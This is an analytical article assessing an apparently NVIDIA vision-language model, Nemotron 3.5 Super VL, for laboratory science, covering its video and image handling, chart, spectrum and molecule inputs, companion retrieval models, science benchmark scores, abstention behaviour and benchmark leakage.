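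Omni then uses a method called Conv3D to combine every two consecutive frames at the start of the encoder. Each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels in both frames, which halves the number of tokens. This loses little detail during a slow colour change, because the two frames are nearly identical. But if a droplet splits between the frames, the same set of vectors has to represent it before and after the split.

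A further method, Efficient Video Sampling (EVS), is optional and works only when the model is in use, not in training. It comes after the projector and removes tokens that have hardly changed since the previous pair of frames. For each position in the image, it compares the token z at time t with the one before it:

dₜ = 1 − cos(zₜ, zₜ₋₁)

A value near 0 means the tokens are almost the same. EVS keeps the tokens with the highest values across the whole video, up to a set number, and always keeps all of the first pair of frames. In a video of a titration, it would keep the flask when the colour changes and drop most of the motionless bench.

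NVIDIA measured the savings on a video of 512 frames, each 512 by 512 pixels, and the accuracy on four tests of general video understanding:

| Method | Input tokens | Time to first output token (seconds) | Average accuracy with 256 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 141,000 | 8.0 | 66.7% |
| Conv3D | 75,000 | 6.0 | 66.6% |
| Conv3D, and EVS dropping half the tokens | 42,000 | 5.3 | 66.3% |

The token counts agree with the design. Without either method, 512 frames at 256 tokens each produce about 131,000 image tokens. Pairing reduces this to about 65,500, and EVS keeps half of those. The remaining 10,000 or so tokens in each count are presumably text, such as frame labels.

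On everyday video, this saving lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. When EVS drops 90% of the tokens, average accuracy falls further, to 63.5%. On LongVideoBench, the most sensitive of the four tests, it falls from 67.2% to 61.0%. None of the four tests uses laboratory video. EVS compares each pair of frames only with the previous pair, so it could miss a crystal that grows very slowly, because each change would be small even if the first and last frames looked quite different.

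Frame size is another limit. In training, Omni's video frames had between 256 and 1,024 patches, while a full 1080p frame would have about 8,100. Even at 1,024 patches, each side of a 1080p frame shrinks by a factor of 2.8, so a digital thermometer that is easy to read in the recording may be illegible in the frame the encoder receives.

With pairing, 256 frames of 512 by 512 pixels need about 33,000 tokens, or 3% of Super VL's context window, so the window is not what keeps the number of frames low. A researcher who knows when the event of interest occurs can select frames around it and send them as separate images, which avoids pairing and allows a higher resolution. NVIDIA also used separate images when training Super VL to track objects.

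NVIDIA also trained the model to investigate videos with code. Kimi K2.6 generated 14,169 worked examples in which an agent inspects chosen frames, outlines objects and reconstructs the geometry of a scene before answering. This training raised the average score across 20 tests of images and video from 50.5% to 54.8%. Most of the gain was in spatial reasoning. Scores on the four tests of general video understanding rose by an average of one percentage point.

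### How NVIDIA added vision to a text model

The base model had never received an image, and it can't use the vectors that a new projector produces. NVIDIA therefore trained the projector first. In Omni's version of this stage, NVIDIA froze all the other parts and used 9.35 million examples, totalling 15.5 billion tokens. The model receives an image and has to produce the matching text, and training uses the errors to adjust the projector until the language model can use its vectors. Freezing the language model keeps it from adapting to vectors that are still mostly noise.

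*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* lists datasets that NVIDIA had previously used for Super VL's projector. They include image captions, questions about images, counting exercises, tables and a large collection of Chinese documents.

NVIDIA trained the language and vision parts of Super VL together during supervised fine-tuning. It used two rounds because it found that learning vision and text at the same time was difficult. The first round covered a broad mixture of data, and a smaller second round changed the proportions to strengthen what the model had not learned well enough. The fine-tuning data came to about 54 billion tokens, of which 47.5%, or roughly 26 billion, were for vision. The vision tokens equal a thousandth of the text tokens in the model's earlier training.

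Most of the data categories are useful to scientists but not specific to science: charts, tables, printed text, long documents, computer screens and video. The data also include visual reasoning about mathematics and science. NVIDIA added examples made with open models such as Qwen3.5, in which each reasoning step refers to something visible in the image. It also filtered out invented labels and misread values. The descriptions don't list micrographs, gels or spectra as separate categories.

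During reinforcement learning, the last problem set for the image-reasoning specialist contained 8,366 questions about charts and 5,482 about documents, tables and printed text. For the video specialist, NVIDIA froze the encoder and projector and trained only the language model. The specialists for images, video and visual tools then supplied 60% of the prompts in the second stage of the multi-teacher distillation.

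Experience with Bolt shows that visual skill depends on more than the encoder. To make Bolt, NVIDIA compressed Super VL's language model using text skills as the guide, then reattached the original encoder. Retraining the projector and fine-tuning again with many images were critical to recovering the vision scores. A laboratory that trains Super VL further on text alone could have a milder form of the same problem, so it should retest the model on images afterwards.

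### Whether vision cost the model any skill on text

NVIDIA compared Nano Omni with the text model on which it is based, and found small losses on science questions and larger ones in mathematics and coding:

| Text test | Subject | Text model | Nano Omni | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 73.0 | 72.2 | −0.8 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 33.3 | 32.0 | −1.3 |
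| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 68.3 | 63.2 | −5.1 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 89.1 | 82.1 | −7.0 |
| IFBench | Following instructions | 71.5 | 74.2 | +2.7 |
| AA-LCR | Long documents | 35.9 | 41.0 | +5.1 |

The two programming scores for Omni come from single runs, so part of those differences may be chance. NVIDIA also added audio and trained the model further on text, so vision may not have caused either the losses or the gains.

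The effect of vision training on Super VL's text skills is unknown. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares the finished model with other models, but not with a version that had the same training without images. A comparison with Nemotron 3 Super wouldn't isolate that effect either, because NVIDIA also changed other parts of the training. NVIDIA kept slightly more than half of the fine-tuning tokens as text, which should limit any loss of text skills.

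## Which scientific inputs the model can use

Super VL accepts any ordinary image, so a chemist can upload a scanned article, a spectrum or a photograph of a gel and get an answer. NVIDIA has described training and tests for only some of these image types, and the evidence is strongest for charts and document pages. NVIDIA's main comparison with other models has no separate test of spectra, micrographs or drawn molecules.

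| Input | Where NVIDIA names it | Nearest test with images | Super VL's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and tables | Intended uses and training data | MMLongBench-Doc | 62.8% |
| Charts and figures | Intended uses and training data | CharXiv | 80.8% |
| Drawn chemical structures | Not a listed category of training data | None | – |
| Spectra | Not a listed category of training data | None | – |
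| Microscope and laboratory images | Not a listed category of training data | V*, on everyday scenes | 85.6% |
| Molecules as SMILES | Worked example in the November recipe | None, because the input is text | – |

NVIDIA says the life-science companies Lila Sciences, Terray Therapeutics and Therna use the model for work that includes extracting chemical knowledge, planning experiments and designing laboratory protocols. These descriptions don't specify which inputs the model uses. Extracting chemical knowledge, for example, could mean reading the molecules drawn in a patent or only the text around them.

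### NVIDIA's scores on images

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares Super VL with four other open models on 11 tests that involve images, video or screenshots. NVIDIA ran all the models itself, with the same prompts and scoring. The scores are percentages:

| Test | What it asks about | Super VL | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | Inkling Small | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
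| CharXiv | Charts from research papers | 80.8 | 83.5 | 85.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| MMLongBench-Doc | Long documents | 62.8 | 63.7 | 67.9 | 49.1 | 65.8 |
| OCR-Reasoning | Images containing text | 65.1 | 64.3 | 67.1 | 54.7 | 64.6 |
| OCRBench v2, English | Images containing text | 68.1 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| OCRBench v2, Chinese | Images containing text | 59.2 | 67.3 | 68.3 | 52.4 | 56.8 |
| MathVision | Mathematics problems with diagrams | 78.2 | 83.3 | 87.5 | 78.8 | 82.5 |
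| BabyVision | Basic visual puzzles | 29.6 | 35.7 | 46.8 | 24.7 | 39.1 |
| V* | Small details in large images | 85.6 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 70.5 | 88.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, full | Expert questions, some with images | 29.2 | 24.4 | 38.8 | 31.6 | 35.1 |
| Video-MME-v2 | Video without subtitles | 32.9 | 31.2 | 45.1 | – | 14.8 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer from screenshots | 52.1 | 51.5 | 55.8 | – | 68.9 |

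Super VL doesn't come first on any of the 11 benchmarks. It is close to the best model at reading English text in images, but 7 points behind on V*, 9 on MathVision and 17 on BabyVision. The gap is widest on questions that depend least on words. CharXiv is the only benchmark made up entirely of scientific images.

The score on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret, because most of its questions have no image. The full exam has 2,500 questions, of which 2,158 are text only, and NVIDIA reports a separate score of 31.79% for those. Subtracting the correct answers on text questions from the total gives an estimate for the other 342:

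(0.2920 × 2,500 − 0.3179 × 2,158) / 342 = (730 − 686) / 342 ≈ 13%

The same calculation gives 21% for Inkling Small, 26% for both Qwen3.5-122B and GLM-5.3 Flash, and 34% for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Super VL beats Qwen3.5 on the text questions, 32% to 24%, but appears to get only half as many of the image questions right. These estimates are rough because NVIDIA ran the full exam once, and if the text score comes from a different run, a difference of ten correct answers would shift the estimate by 3 percentage points. Still, the example shows how a model can get a respectable score on a multimodal exam mainly because of its text skills.

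None of these scores measures how consistent the model's answers are on a single image. Before trusting an answer, a laboratory can repeat the question several times with small changes, such as a different crop of the image, and see whether the answer changes.

### Papers and tables

NVIDIA's focus is business documents, but some training examples required the model to combine evidence from text, tables, charts and diagrams on different pages. Reading a chemistry paper often requires this too, for instance when a table on page 4 gives a reaction's yield and a scheme on page 9 shows the conditions.

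MMLongBench-Doc tests this skill on documents that include academic papers, brochures, guidebooks and financial reports. Super VL answered 62.8% of the questions correctly. The score doesn't measure its performance on papers alone. Papers have a more regular layout than brochures, but their tables can be denser.

On OCRBench v2, which tests how well models read text in images, Super VL is level with both Qwen models in English but 8 to 9 points behind in Chinese. A group that extracts data from scanned Chinese journals has good reason to test Qwen first.

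Tables are risky inputs because a small visual error can produce a plausible but false value. For example, if the model reads a melting point from the row below, it will report a reasonable-looking number that belongs to another compound. When the publisher supplies the table as a spreadsheet or web page, giving the model that version avoids the problem.

### Charts and figures

CharXiv provides the best evidence that Super VL can use scientific images. The test uses charts from preprints in fields such as physics, biology, computer science and economics. NVIDIA reports the model's score on the reasoning questions, which require more than reading a label and might ask, for example, which of several curves levels off first. Super VL answered 80.8% of these questions correctly, almost the same as the 80.5% people scored when Wang and colleagues introduced the test in 2024.

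That is a good result for one chart, but an agent may need several. If each answer has a probability of 0.808 of being correct, and the errors are independent, the probability of getting five charts right is

0.808⁵ ≈ 0.34.

For Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, which scored 85.8%, it is about 0.46. A difference of 5 points on the test becomes 12 points over five charts.

NVIDIA also trained Super VL for this kind of test. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* describes reusing Super VL's fine-tuning data for the smaller model, with more weight on vision, and lists material for CharXiv and BabyVision in that data. Training for a type of question is legitimate, and it doesn't guarantee a high score, as the BabyVision result shows. But a laboratory whose figures look different from those in preprints may see lower accuracy than NVIDIA did.

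Test questions leaking into the training data would be a more serious problem. NVIDIA checked its post-training data against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples, about 0.09% of the total. The check compares the wording of questions, so an example that pairs a benchmark's chart with a different question could pass.

CharXiv scores are also weak evidence of how well the model reads chemistry figures such as reaction schemes, since the benchmark's charts mostly plot data. The original data are a better input than a chart of them. Many journals publish the data as supplementary files, which the model can process with a short program.

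### Drawn molecules and SMILES

A chemist can give Super VL a molecule as a drawing or as a line of SMILES text, which doesn't use the vision encoder. SMILES is better supported, and NVIDIA uses it in its drug-metabolism example. The training data for vision include scientific reasoning, which may cover some drawn molecules, but NVIDIA reports no accuracy for recognising them. The model's scores on the chemistry tests ChemBench and ether0 don't show whether it can read a drawing.

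Converting a drawing to SMILES requires recognising how the atoms are arranged in space as well as which atoms are present. The amino acid alanine, for example, exists in two mirror-image forms, written `C[C@H](N)C(=O)O` and `C[C@@H](N)C(=O)O`, which differ by a single character. In a drawing, they may differ only in whether one bond is a solid wedge, pointing towards the viewer, or a dashed one, pointing away. The body builds proteins mainly from the first form, so confusing the two can ruin a prediction even if every atom is correct.

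Earlier models had this weakness. In *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research*, Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi, Ríos-García and colleagues (2025) introduced MaCBench, a set of questions about extracting data from the literature, carrying out experiments and interpreting results, and used it to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 90B Vision. The models were good at matching hand-drawn molecules to SMILES, but close to chance at identifying the three-dimensional arrangement around an atom. All four models date from 2024, and Super VL could do much better, but without a published score, a laboratory has to test it itself.

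A chemist can check how the model read a drawing of a molecule by asking for the SMILES string, redrawing the molecule from it with standard chemistry software, and comparing the two drawings. If the structure is correct, later steps can use the text instead of the image.

### Spectra

An infrared spectrum shows how much light a sample absorbs at each wavenumber, the number of light waves that fit in a centimetre. If a spectrum covers 4,000 wavenumbers and the software draws it 1,000 pixels wide, each pixel covers four wavenumbers. Two peaks two wavenumbers apart are then only half a pixel apart and merge into one line before the image reaches the model, so better vision or longer reasoning cannot separate them.

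To show two peaks, the drawing needs at least one pixel between them for the dip, so their centres must be at least two pixels apart. For a range R and a separation Δ, the minimum width in pixels is

W = 2R / Δ = 2 × 4,000 / 2 = 4,000.

An image of 4,000 by 800 pixels would take about 3,100 tokens, just within the limit for the earlier Omni model. But each token would cover 32 wavenumbers, and its vector would have to preserve the one-pixel gap between the two peaks. Plotting only the region of interest is safer. If 200 wavenumbers fill 1,000 pixels, the peaks are ten pixels apart, and an image 600 pixels high takes about 590 tokens.

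Hydrogen chloride gas has pairs of lines about this close together, because chlorine has two common isotopes of slightly different mass. Most spectra of liquids and solids can be read at lower resolution, because their peaks are often ten or more wavenumbers wide and many routine measurements don't resolve details finer than about four wavenumbers. A plot of the whole spectrum may be enough to show that a compound has the strong absorption near 1,700 wavenumbers typical of a carbon–oxygen double bond.

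The instrument's data file keeps all the detail. With a reading every half wavenumber, it has 8,000 rows. At roughly ten tokens per row, that is about 80,000 tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the small plot. The model would also have to find the peaks among thousands of similar numbers, which language models do unreliably.

It is usually better for the model to call a program that finds the peaks and returns a short list of their positions and heights. For hydrogen chloride, the list might include lines at 2,906.2 and 2,904.1 wavenumbers, with the first about three times as strong as the second. The model can then attribute the ratio to chlorine's two isotopes, since the lighter one is about three times as common as the heavier one.

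MaCBench supports this division of labour. The researchers gave the four models some information both as images and as text, including the positions of peaks in X-ray diffraction patterns, and the models did better with text. They also had trouble interpreting mass spectra and nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. If a tool finds the peaks, however, Super VL's vision is no longer an advantage, because a text-only model could use the same list of peaks.

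Vision is still useful when the only surviving copy of a spectrum is a figure in an old paper. The model can locate the figure, request a crop and describe the main peaks. A chemist who needs exact peak positions should trace the curve with digitising software.

### Microscope images, laboratory photographs and video

V* is the benchmark in NVIDIA's comparison closest to a microscopy test, but its pictures show everyday scenes. Super VL's score of 85.6% gives some idea of how well it notices details, but not of whether it can interpret them in a micrograph, because recognising a dividing cell is harder to learn from ordinary photographs than finding a handbag in a crowd.

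NVIDIA trained the model to use image tools that would help in a laboratory, including tools for cropping, zooming, counting objects, analysing colours, finding differences and comparing images side by side. A biologist could connect a cell-counting program, let the model choose the region to count, and have it compare the counts before and after a treatment. The quality of the counts would depend mainly on the program.

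Microscope cameras can also record more levels of brightness than an ordinary image file holds. A 12-bit camera distinguishes 4,096 levels, while the 8-bit images that vision-language models usually take have 256. Converting to 8 bits merges every 16 neighbouring levels into one, unless the user first stretches the contrast in the range that matters. Fluorescence measurements should therefore use the original file and image-analysis software.

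Photographs of the laboratory may be easier for the model. The four 2024 models in MaCBench were good at identifying equipment, and flasks and balances look much the same in every laboratory. Judging how equipment is arranged is harder. MaCBench found weak spatial reasoning in all four models, and Super VL scored 29.6% on BabyVision, which includes following lines and comparing shapes. That score does not support relying on Super VL to check whether the tubing on an apparatus runs to the correct outlet.

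Super VL scored 32.9% on the video benchmark Video-MME-v2, 12 points behind Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Super VL was also trained to track objects, which could help with following cells or droplets. The published tracking tests use general video, so a laboratory would have to compare the model's tracks with some drawn by hand.

Screenshots are another possible input, which is useful because many instruments have control software with no programming interface. In OSWorld, a model receives only screenshots and has up to 100 steps to complete a task with the mouse and keyboard. Super VL scored 52.1% on average, including partial credit, compared with 68.9% for GLM-5.3 Flash. At that level, it could help find a setting or export a file under supervision, but it shouldn't run an instrument alone.

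### Using a separate document reader and retriever

A laboratory with a large collection of papers can first use NVIDIA's smaller models to convert pages to text or find the relevant ones, instead of giving every page to Super VL. A thousand 12-page articles would come to about 40 million image tokens at Omni's maximum resolution, 40 times what the context window holds.

Nemotron 3.5 Parse, which NVIDIA released on 17 October 2026, is a document reader with 0.63 billion parameters. It divides a page into text, tables, charts and headings, puts them in reading order and records their positions. *NVIDIA, 문서 파싱 모델 Nemotron 3.5 Parse의 합성 데이터 1,889만 건과 미세조정* (2026), a summary from the Korean PyTorch community, describes the synthetic training data NVIDIA published: 9.98 million charts, 1 million tables and 7.91 million multilingual documents. None of the three sets is specifically for chemical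 structures or spectra.

The Nemotron-Parse document readers predate Super VL. *NVIDIA Nemotron-Parse 1.1* (2025) presented an 885-million-parameter version that already marked the position and type of each block of text. NVIDIA recommends the later Parse 2.0 for uses that include preparing documents for human review. The company also says Parse 2.0 reads handwriting better, which could help with old laboratory notebooks.

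Parse 3.5 processes 13.5 pages a second on one H200, a data-centre GPU, with 512 simultaneous requests. Adding a drafting model raises this to 20.4 pages a second, at which rate the thousand articles would take about ten minutes. According to the drafting model's documentation, the speed test doesn't guarantee identical output, so a laboratory should compare a few tables produced with and without the drafting model.

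NVIDIA adapted Parse to dental charts as an example of extending it to a new kind of document. Fine-tuning raised the success rate from 0% to 95.85%, and reinforcement learning added 0.73 percentage points. But the 256 test pages came from the same generator as the training pages, and real forms, with stains and crossed-out entries, could be much harder.

Nemotron 3.5 Embed finds pages that may answer a question. It turns the question and each page into vectors, q and d, and ranks the pages by

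s(q, d) = cos(q, d).

The score is high when the two vectors point in similar directions, as they should for a question about the melting point of caffeine and a page with a table of melting points. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) describes versions with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters that accept both text and page images. Text vectors are the same as in the previous Embed model, so a laboratory that has already indexed its articles as text can add scanned pages without re-indexing those articles.

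One vector per page keeps the index small, but it has to summarise everything on the page. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) presents an alternative called late interaction, which keeps many vectors for each page and compares them separately:

s(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Each part of the question is paired with the most similar part of the page, so a page can match because of a single table row even if the rest of it is about something else. The disadvantage is a much larger index.

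Nemotron 3.5 Rerank then scores each of the best candidate pages together with the question. Oldridge reports that this step improves retrieval and reduces the number of tokens an agent uses. As of 30 November 2026, Rerank led the ViDoRe v3.1 test, and Embed led ViDoRe v3 among models with one vector per page. ViDoRe v3 covers ten professional fields, according to *Nemotron ColEmbed V2*, and concentrates on complex business documents. A good result there makes the models worth trying on a collection of papers, but doesn't measure how well they find a particular spectrum.

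Embed might select 100 pages from the thousand articles, and Rerank might then choose the best ten. Super VL would receive about 33,000 image tokens instead of 40 million. Parse could supply the text and tables of those ten pages and the positions of their figures, so the software could crop each figure from the original scan at full resolution.

Each additional model can also introduce errors that Super VL cannot detect. If Embed misses the right page, the answer may come from a less relevant one, and if Parse shifts a column, Super VL receives a well-formatted table with wrong values. Sending the original image of a table with the extracted text adds a few hundred tokens, but the model or a person checking its answer could then catch the mistake.

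## Results on science benchmarks

Super VL does well on text-based science tests, but it doesn't beat the best open models on most of them. In November, NVIDIA published a chart in which the model leads on seven of 11 science benchmarks. The two results NVIDIA highlights, both in chemistry, come from tests without images. In the October technical report, which compares seven open models, Super VL ranks third to fifth on every text-based science test.

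### The November chart

NVIDIA's November technical post compares four models on 11 benchmarks. Super VL scores highest on seven, including ChemBench (75.9) and ether0 (39). NVIDIA uses the comparison to support its claim of "frontier level accuracy" in science.

Seven wins would be unlikely if the four models were equally good. Each model would then have a one-in-four chance of leading on any benchmark, and the probability that a particular model leads on at least seven would be

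Σ C(11, k) (1/4)ᵏ (3/4)¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.008, summed from k = 7 to 11.

This assumes that the benchmarks are independent and that nobody chose them with the results in mind. A vendor could run 20 benchmarks, lead on only seven, and publish those seven with four others, and its chart would look just as good. Counting wins also leaves out the margins. A model that leads by one point on seven tests and trails by ten on the other four is three points behind on average.

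The November chart shows Super VL ahead of three other models on most of the tests it includes, which is a much weaker result than being at the frontier. The choice of tests and rivals matters, because the same model leads on none of the science tests in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*.

### What ChemBench and ether0 ask

*A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models* (2025) introduced ChemBench, a set of more than 2,800 questions on chemical knowledge, reasoning and intuition. About nine in ten are multiple-choice, and most of the others require a numerical answer. One type of question is how many signals a given molecule's proton NMR spectrum would show. The spectrum has one signal for each group of hydrogen atoms that share the same surroundings, so the answer for the solvent ethyl acetate is three.

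A chemist could answer that question by looking at a printed spectrum, but the model receives only a line of text, such as `CCOC(C)=O`, and has to work out the number from the structure. A high score on such questions is therefore not evidence that the model can read a spectrum.

ChemBench gives credit only for completely correct answers, with a small tolerance for numbers. Guessing still helps on the multiple-choice questions. If every question had four options, and the model knew a share k of the answers and guessed the rest, its expected score would be

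k + (1 − k)/4.

A score of 75.9% would then correspond to answering about 68% of the questions without guessing. This correction is only rough because the real questions have varying numbers of options.

The 2025 paper also compared models with 19 people on a varied set of 251 questions. On average, the best models at the time outscored the best chemists in the study. Super VL's score is good, but beating chemists on these questions no longer places a model among the most capable.

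ether0 is harder to guess, because many of its tasks require the model to write a molecule in SMILES. The tasks include predicting the product of a reaction, proposing a synthesis and changing a molecule to make it more soluble. A question might ask for a molecule with the formula C₃H₆O that contains a ketone, a carbon–oxygen double bond between two other carbon atoms. Acetone, `CC(=O)C`, is correct. Propanal, `CCC=O`, has the right formula but fails, because its double bond is at the end of the chain.

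A program can check both conditions without a stored answer, which is useful when a question has many correct solutions. Other ether0 tasks compare the answer with a known reaction product or use software to estimate a property. Because the two benchmarks differ in format, the gap between 75.9 and 39 doesn't mean the model knows twice as much of what ChemBench tests as of what ether0 tests.

The public ether0 test has only 325 questions. For a score of 39%, the standard error is

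√(0.39 × 0.61 / 325) ≈ 2.7 percentage points,

compared with 0.8 for ChemBench's score. A lead of two or three points on ether0 could easily disappear with a different set of similar questions, while the same lead on ChemBench would be more reliable.

Ether0 was originally the name of a specialised model with 24 billion parameters. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning on 577,790 chemistry tasks, and in 2025 it outperformed general frontier models and human experts on such tasks. A laboratory that mainly wants to predict reactions or edit molecules should therefore also test specialised models, which can be much smaller than Super VL.

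### General science, physics and scientific programming

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* covers more subjects and names all its rivals. As with the image tests, NVIDIA ran all seven models itself. The scores below are percentages, and none of these tests includes images:

| Test | Super VL | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Inkling Small | GLM-5.3 Flash |
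|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 89.5 | 87.0 | 86.7 | 92.7 | 89.7 | 88.6 | 91.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 31.8 | 29.2 | 24.2 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 36.5 |
| The same, with tools | 46.0 | 37.4 | 47.5 | – | 45.1 | 47.8 | 55.3 |
| SciCode, single steps | 47.1 | 42.0 | 39.8 | 46.6 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| SciCode, whole problems | 15.1 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 18.7 | 17.5 |
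| CritPt | 10.9 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 9.1 | 9.7 |

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. All seven models score between 86% and 93%, so the test no longer separates them well. Super VL scores three percentage points below Qwen3.8 Flash-Next, a difference of about six questions.

Scores can differ more on Humanity's Last Exam, where Super VL is eight points behind Qwen3.8 Flash-Next. Its score rises from 31.8% to 46.0% when it can run Python code and search the web. Using these tools is closer to how a scientific agent would work, but a web search may also find published answers to exam questions. NVIDIA obtained the tool-assisted score in a separate internal setup.

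SciCode contains 65 research problems written by scientists and divided into 288 steps. One problem might ask for a program that calculates the forces between atoms, moves the atoms, and then computes their total energy. NVIDIA gives the model the scientific background for each step and runs the resulting code against tests.

Super VL passes 47% of the steps but completes only 15% of the problems. With an average of 4.4 steps per problem and independent errors, one would expect a rate of about

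0.471⁴·⁴ ≈ 0.04.

The actual rate is higher, partly because some problems have few steps and because the errors probably cluster. The model seems to solve some problems from start to finish and fail repeatedly on others. For a researcher who wants a complete simulation, the 15% is more relevant than the 47%.

CritPt tests research-level physics with 70 problems, and NVIDIA generated five answers to each. Super VL got 38 of the 350 answers right, compared with 55 for Qwen3.8 Flash-Next and 11 for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Artificial Analysis, an outside company, scored the answers with its official grading service.

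Small differences in the table mean little. When NVIDIA evaluated the same 16-bit model again, its SciCode scores were 47.5% and 15.8% instead of 47.1% and 15.1%. The 0.4-point change on single steps is almost as large as Super VL's 0.5-point lead over Qwen3.8 Flash-Next.

NVIDIA also published results for an earlier version of the post-trained model, which scored higher than the final version on several science benchmarks. GPQA Diamond fell from 90.3% to 89.5%, the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam from 33.0% to 31.8%, and whole SciCode problems from 17.9% to 15.8%. The later training may have weakened some science skills while improving other abilities, such as answering in several languages. The drops are small enough that chance could also explain some of them.

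### Which model and reasoning mode the scores describe

The same technical report contains much lower science scores for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the small text model. Anyone quoting a score for "Nemotron 3.5" needs to say which model it belongs to. These are the 16-bit results, with the average length of Super VL's answers:

| Test | Super VL | Lightning | Tokens per answer, Super VL |
|---|---|---|---|
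| GPQA Diamond | 89.52% | 76.45% | 14,383 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text questions | 31.79% | 10.80% | 39,253 |
| SciCode, single steps | 47.13% | 32.74% | 6,621 |
| CritPt | 10.86% | 0.00% | 7,347 |

NVIDIA (2026) gives similar figures for the 4-bit version of Lightning in its model card: 75.44%, 11.72% and 32.60% on the first three tests.

Super VL has three reasoning modes: off, medium-effort and regular. Its long answers suggest that NVIDIA used the regular mode. Medium effort lowers scores by about 9% on average, and the same loss on GPQA Diamond would reduce the score to around 81%.

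NVIDIA also tested a method in which several copies of the model attempt a task and the model picks the best attempt. This raised scores on software and web-search tests, but NVIDIA didn't apply it to any of the science tests above. The scores in the table are averages over separate attempts.

### Knowing when not to answer

In scientific work, it matters whether a model declines to answer a question rather than getting it wrong. AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions from science and other fields. NVIDIA used the 600 public questions and reported two figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. The non-hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model did not give a wrong answer, usually because it declined.

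If a is the accuracy and n the non-hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers is

(1 − a)(1 − n).

For Super VL, this is (1 − 0.262)(1 − 0.700), or about 22%. The same calculation for other models gives:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super VL | 26% | 22% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 26% | 62% | 11% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash-Next | 28% | 30% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 45% | 53% | 2% |
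| Inkling Small | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 34% | 20% | 46% |

Super VL answers about as many questions correctly as Qwen3.5-122B but gives only about a third as many wrong answers. That is an advantage for an agent that looks up compounds, because a declined answer can trigger a literature search, while an invented boiling point may go straight into the next calculation. GLM-5.3 Flash gives more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Super VL. This test uses only text, so it doesn't show whether Super VL would decline to read a blurred axis label.

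### When the training data resemble the test

NVIDIA trained Super VL on questions similar to those in some of these tests. Besides the chart material mentioned earlier, *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* lists synthetic datasets that Kimi K3 generated to target GPQA Diamond and SciCode. Training on such data can teach a model useful science, but also the style of a particular exam.

The base model scored 66.2% on GPQA Diamond with five worked examples in the prompt, and the post-trained model scores 89.5% in a different setup. The increase shows how much post-training contributed, but not how much of that gain would carry over to a laboratory's own questions.

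Direct leakage is a separate problem, because a model trained on a test question may remember the answer. To find leaked questions, NVIDIA searched for training examples that resembled benchmark questions in wording or meaning, then had a language model judge the suspicious pairs. The examples it removed matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks, about 6% of the questions it checked.

NVIDIA tested the judge on more than 10,000 altered copies of questions from GPQA Diamond and a software benchmark, including paraphrases and translations. The judge detected 79.1% of the GPQA Diamond copies and 87.5% of the software benchmark copies, with one false alarm. If the judge detected real leaks at the same rates, roughly 3,000 to 5,500 leaked examples would remain after NVIDIA removed 20,671.

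These examples would be a tiny part of the training data, but they could still affect a score. Suppose a model would normally answer 60% of a test's questions correctly, and has memorised the answers to 6% of them. Its expected score becomes

0.94 × 60% + 6% = 62.4%.

An increase of 2.4 points could change which of two models with similar scores ranks higher, which is often what a comparison chart is meant to show, but it wouldn't turn a weak model into a strong one.

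Chemistry tests have additional weaknesses. Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) criticise many of them for using multiple-choice questions, or answers taken from the literature or substitute measures, because these risk leakage or bias. For example, if a solubility program supplies the "correct" answers, a model can score well by reproducing that program's errors. Their benchmark, MolecularIQ, uses only questions whose answers a program can verify from the molecule's structure.

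A question made with MolecularIQ's method could be how many rings aspirin has. The answer is certain, and a test designer can write new questions about molecules that have never appeared in an exam. But many properties that chemists care about, such as toxicity, have to be measured, so the method cannot replace experimental data.

### LitmusBench as a test and a training set

LitmusBench v0.2 contains nearly 50,000 questions on solubility and other molecular properties. NVIDIA intends it for both training and testing. The dataset's full name contains "RL", for reinforcement learning, which requires answers that can be scored automatically.

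A laboratory could use such questions to test whether a model predicts solubility well enough, then train it on more of them if it doesn't. This training makes it harder to retest the model, because the new score is meaningful only if the test questions were not used in training.

Setting aside a random tenth of the questions wouldn't be enough if the dataset has several questions about the same molecule. Suppose it has k questions per molecule and a share t of all questions goes into the test. For any test question, the probability that at least one other question about the same molecule is in the training set is

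1 − tᵏ⁻¹.

With t = 0.1, this is 90% for two questions per molecule and 99% for three. The model might then be trained on aspirin's solubility and tested on how well the body absorbs aspirin. Since absorption depends partly on solubility, the training question would reveal part of the test answer.

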